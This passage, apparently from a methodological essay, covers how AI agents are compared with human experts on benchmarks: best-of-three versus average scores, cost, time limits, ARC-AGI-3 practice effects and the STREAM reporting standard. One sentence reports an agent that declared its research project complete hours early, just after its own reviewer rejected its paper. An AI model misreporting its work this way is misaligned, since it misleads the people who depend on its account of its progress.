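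The average is the right comparison for a manager who is choosing between one expert and one AI run for a job and will use whatever result they get. It also suits work whose quality nobody can check until much later, because extra attempts help little if no one can tell which is best.

If the human score is the best of three attempts, the AI score should also be the best of three, chosen the same way. Picking the human attempt by its final grade and the AI attempt by its test results during development would give the humans an advantage. In a separate analysis, Jaffe and Sherburn kept the best of up to three AI runs by validation score, but their main results use the average.

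An expert attempt cost $9,123 on average and an Opus 5.5 run cost $282, so the same number of attempts cost about 32 times as much for experts. METR (2026) proposes comparing people and AI at equal cost and finding the budget above which people become more cost-effective. On the four TasteVal tasks that Jaffe and Sherburn plotted this way, Opus 5.5 achieved more for less money throughout, so people did not become more cost-effective within the budgets tested.

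### How the time limit changes the ranking

METR's RE-Bench, published in 2024, compared AI agents with human experts on machine-learning research tasks. It is an early example of a ranking that depended on how much time was allowed. With two hours per task, the best agents scored well above the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, they were far ahead.

The 32-hour human score was the best of four separate eight-hour attempts, not the result of one person working for 32 hours. By the calculation above, taking the best of four adds about one standard deviation to the expected score without any extra time per attempt. The AI scores also came from repeated attempts. Cole and colleagues note that some agents did best with many 30-minute attempts and others with fewer two-hour ones.

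According to *WeirdML time horizons*, RE-Bench's experts could use language models, so their scores are not a baseline for unaided people.

In TasteVal, people no longer overtake the best model as an attempt goes on. When Jaffe and Sherburn recalculated the results as if every attempt had ended earlier, Opus 5.5's multiplier stayed between 2.0 and 2.4 at every limit from 10 to 40 hours of computing. But cutting off a 40-hour attempt after ten hours is not the same as setting a ten-hour limit, because people and models may plan around the limit they are given.

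Cole and colleagues found that Opus 5.5 scored 14 points higher on an aircraft design task when told it had eight hours than when told it had four, although 38 of its 48 eight-hour runs finished within four hours. They also found that the time limit can change which model scores higher. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.2 by 5 to 7 points with an eighth of the full time limit or less, but the two were level at a quarter, and Fable led by 10 points at the full limit.

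How researchers divide the time also affects scores. In a randomised test with two models, one full-length run beat the better of two half-length runs by 5.7 points (95% interval 4.2 to 7.2). If people also do better when they don't have to start over, RE-Bench may have understated what one expert could do in 32 hours.

More time does not help every agent equally. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), raising the time limit from 45 to 180 minutes nearly tripled Kimi K3's score, from 0.184 to 0.541, and changed which kind of task it did best on. *Into the Unknown* (2026) tested nine agents on open scientific problems and found no sign that longer runs were better. The agent with the shortest median time, 2.9 hours, did best. However, this study did not vary the time limit, so its result mostly reflects differences between agents.

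An equal limit also doesn't ensure equal effort. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), one agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper. TasteVal avoided this by requiring participants to use the whole computing budget.

### First exposure in ARC-AGI-3

Some benchmarks are meant to measure how people and machines handle something new, so practice would defeat their purpose. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) consists of small puzzle games without instructions, in which players have to work out both the rules and the goal. A model's score on a level is

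(human actions / model actions)²

with a limit on the credit for beating the human count. A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%.

Ten members of the public tried each game. Each person had one attempt and could restart the current level but not return to finished ones. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, or the higher of the two middle values if their number was even. It therefore measures typical rather than best performance, but only among people who completed the level. Later levels count most towards the score, and the people who completed them are probably better than average.

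The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games is based on a much easier test. A game could enter the benchmark if at least two of the ten people finished it. If each person had a 30% chance of finishing a game, it would pass this test about 85% of the time. The claim therefore doesn't show that a typical person can solve every game.

The one-attempt rule prevents practice on the same game but not across games. Each person played about nine games in a 90-minute session. By the fifth game, they would have known how the controls work and that the first level is an easy introduction. The foundation does not report randomizing the order of games or analyzing whether people improved during a session.

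Practice would reduce the human action counts, making the benchmark harder for models. If it reduced them by 10%, a model's score would fall by 19% because of the square in the formula, apart from the effect of the limit. This hardly mattered in March 2026, when leading models scored below 1%. The Decoder reports a score of 30.2% for Opus 5 in July, apparently on the same benchmark. Without that 10% practice effect in the baseline, the score would have been about 37%.

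Pay may have had the opposite effect. Participants earned $115 to $140 per session plus $5 for each game they solved, with no bonus for using few actions. Paying them for efficiency might have produced a stricter baseline. The $5 bonus also led a few participants to abandon hard games and rush through easier ones, and the foundation excluded their sessions.

Testing human participants under one protocol still improved on the first ARC benchmark. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), only two people had initially tested the first benchmark's private tasks, and outside studies of its public tasks differed in participants, motivation, time limits and interface. To measure the effect of practice, the foundation could randomise the order of games and compare how many actions participants take in the same game when it comes early or late in a session.

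### What STREAM asks developers to report

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for how AI developers report tests of chemical and biological capabilities. The standard does not cover the quality of the tests themselves. For a human baseline, it requires developers to report at least the number of participants, their qualifications, their scores, the time allowed and the resources they could use.

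Full credit also requires information on:

- how the developer recruited and motivated participants
- how long they spent on a typical question
- how uncertain the human scores are
- why the developer chose that summary of the scores, which should cover the choice between best and average
- any important differences between the human and AI tests

A developer without a human baseline must explain why and offer another way to interpret the model's score.

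For uplift studies, McCaslin and colleagues give only provisional advice, based partly on interviews with people who have run them. They suggest running pilot tests, monitoring for rule-breaking, and collecting data on participants' education and experience with AI. They also say developers should report what the sample size can and cannot show, what AI training participants received, and which models and safeguards were used. If only the AI group gets training, it may also learn about the subject, so they suggest training both groups, as Active Site did.

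Neither part specifically calls for reporting the task order, whether it was random, how much practice people had with the format, or whether they learned their results between tasks. The advice on uplift studies also doesn't cover counterbalancing or washouts. The only mention of random order is in an example where graders see the answers shuffled so that earlier ones don't influence their marks.

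The standard requires developers to report any other feature of the testing that may have significantly affected human performance, so a developer who suspected a practice effect would have to mention it. But a developer who had never checked for one could meet the requirements without reporting the task order. Recording each task's position in a session would take very little effort, and if the order varied between people, readers could compare early and late attempts at the same task.
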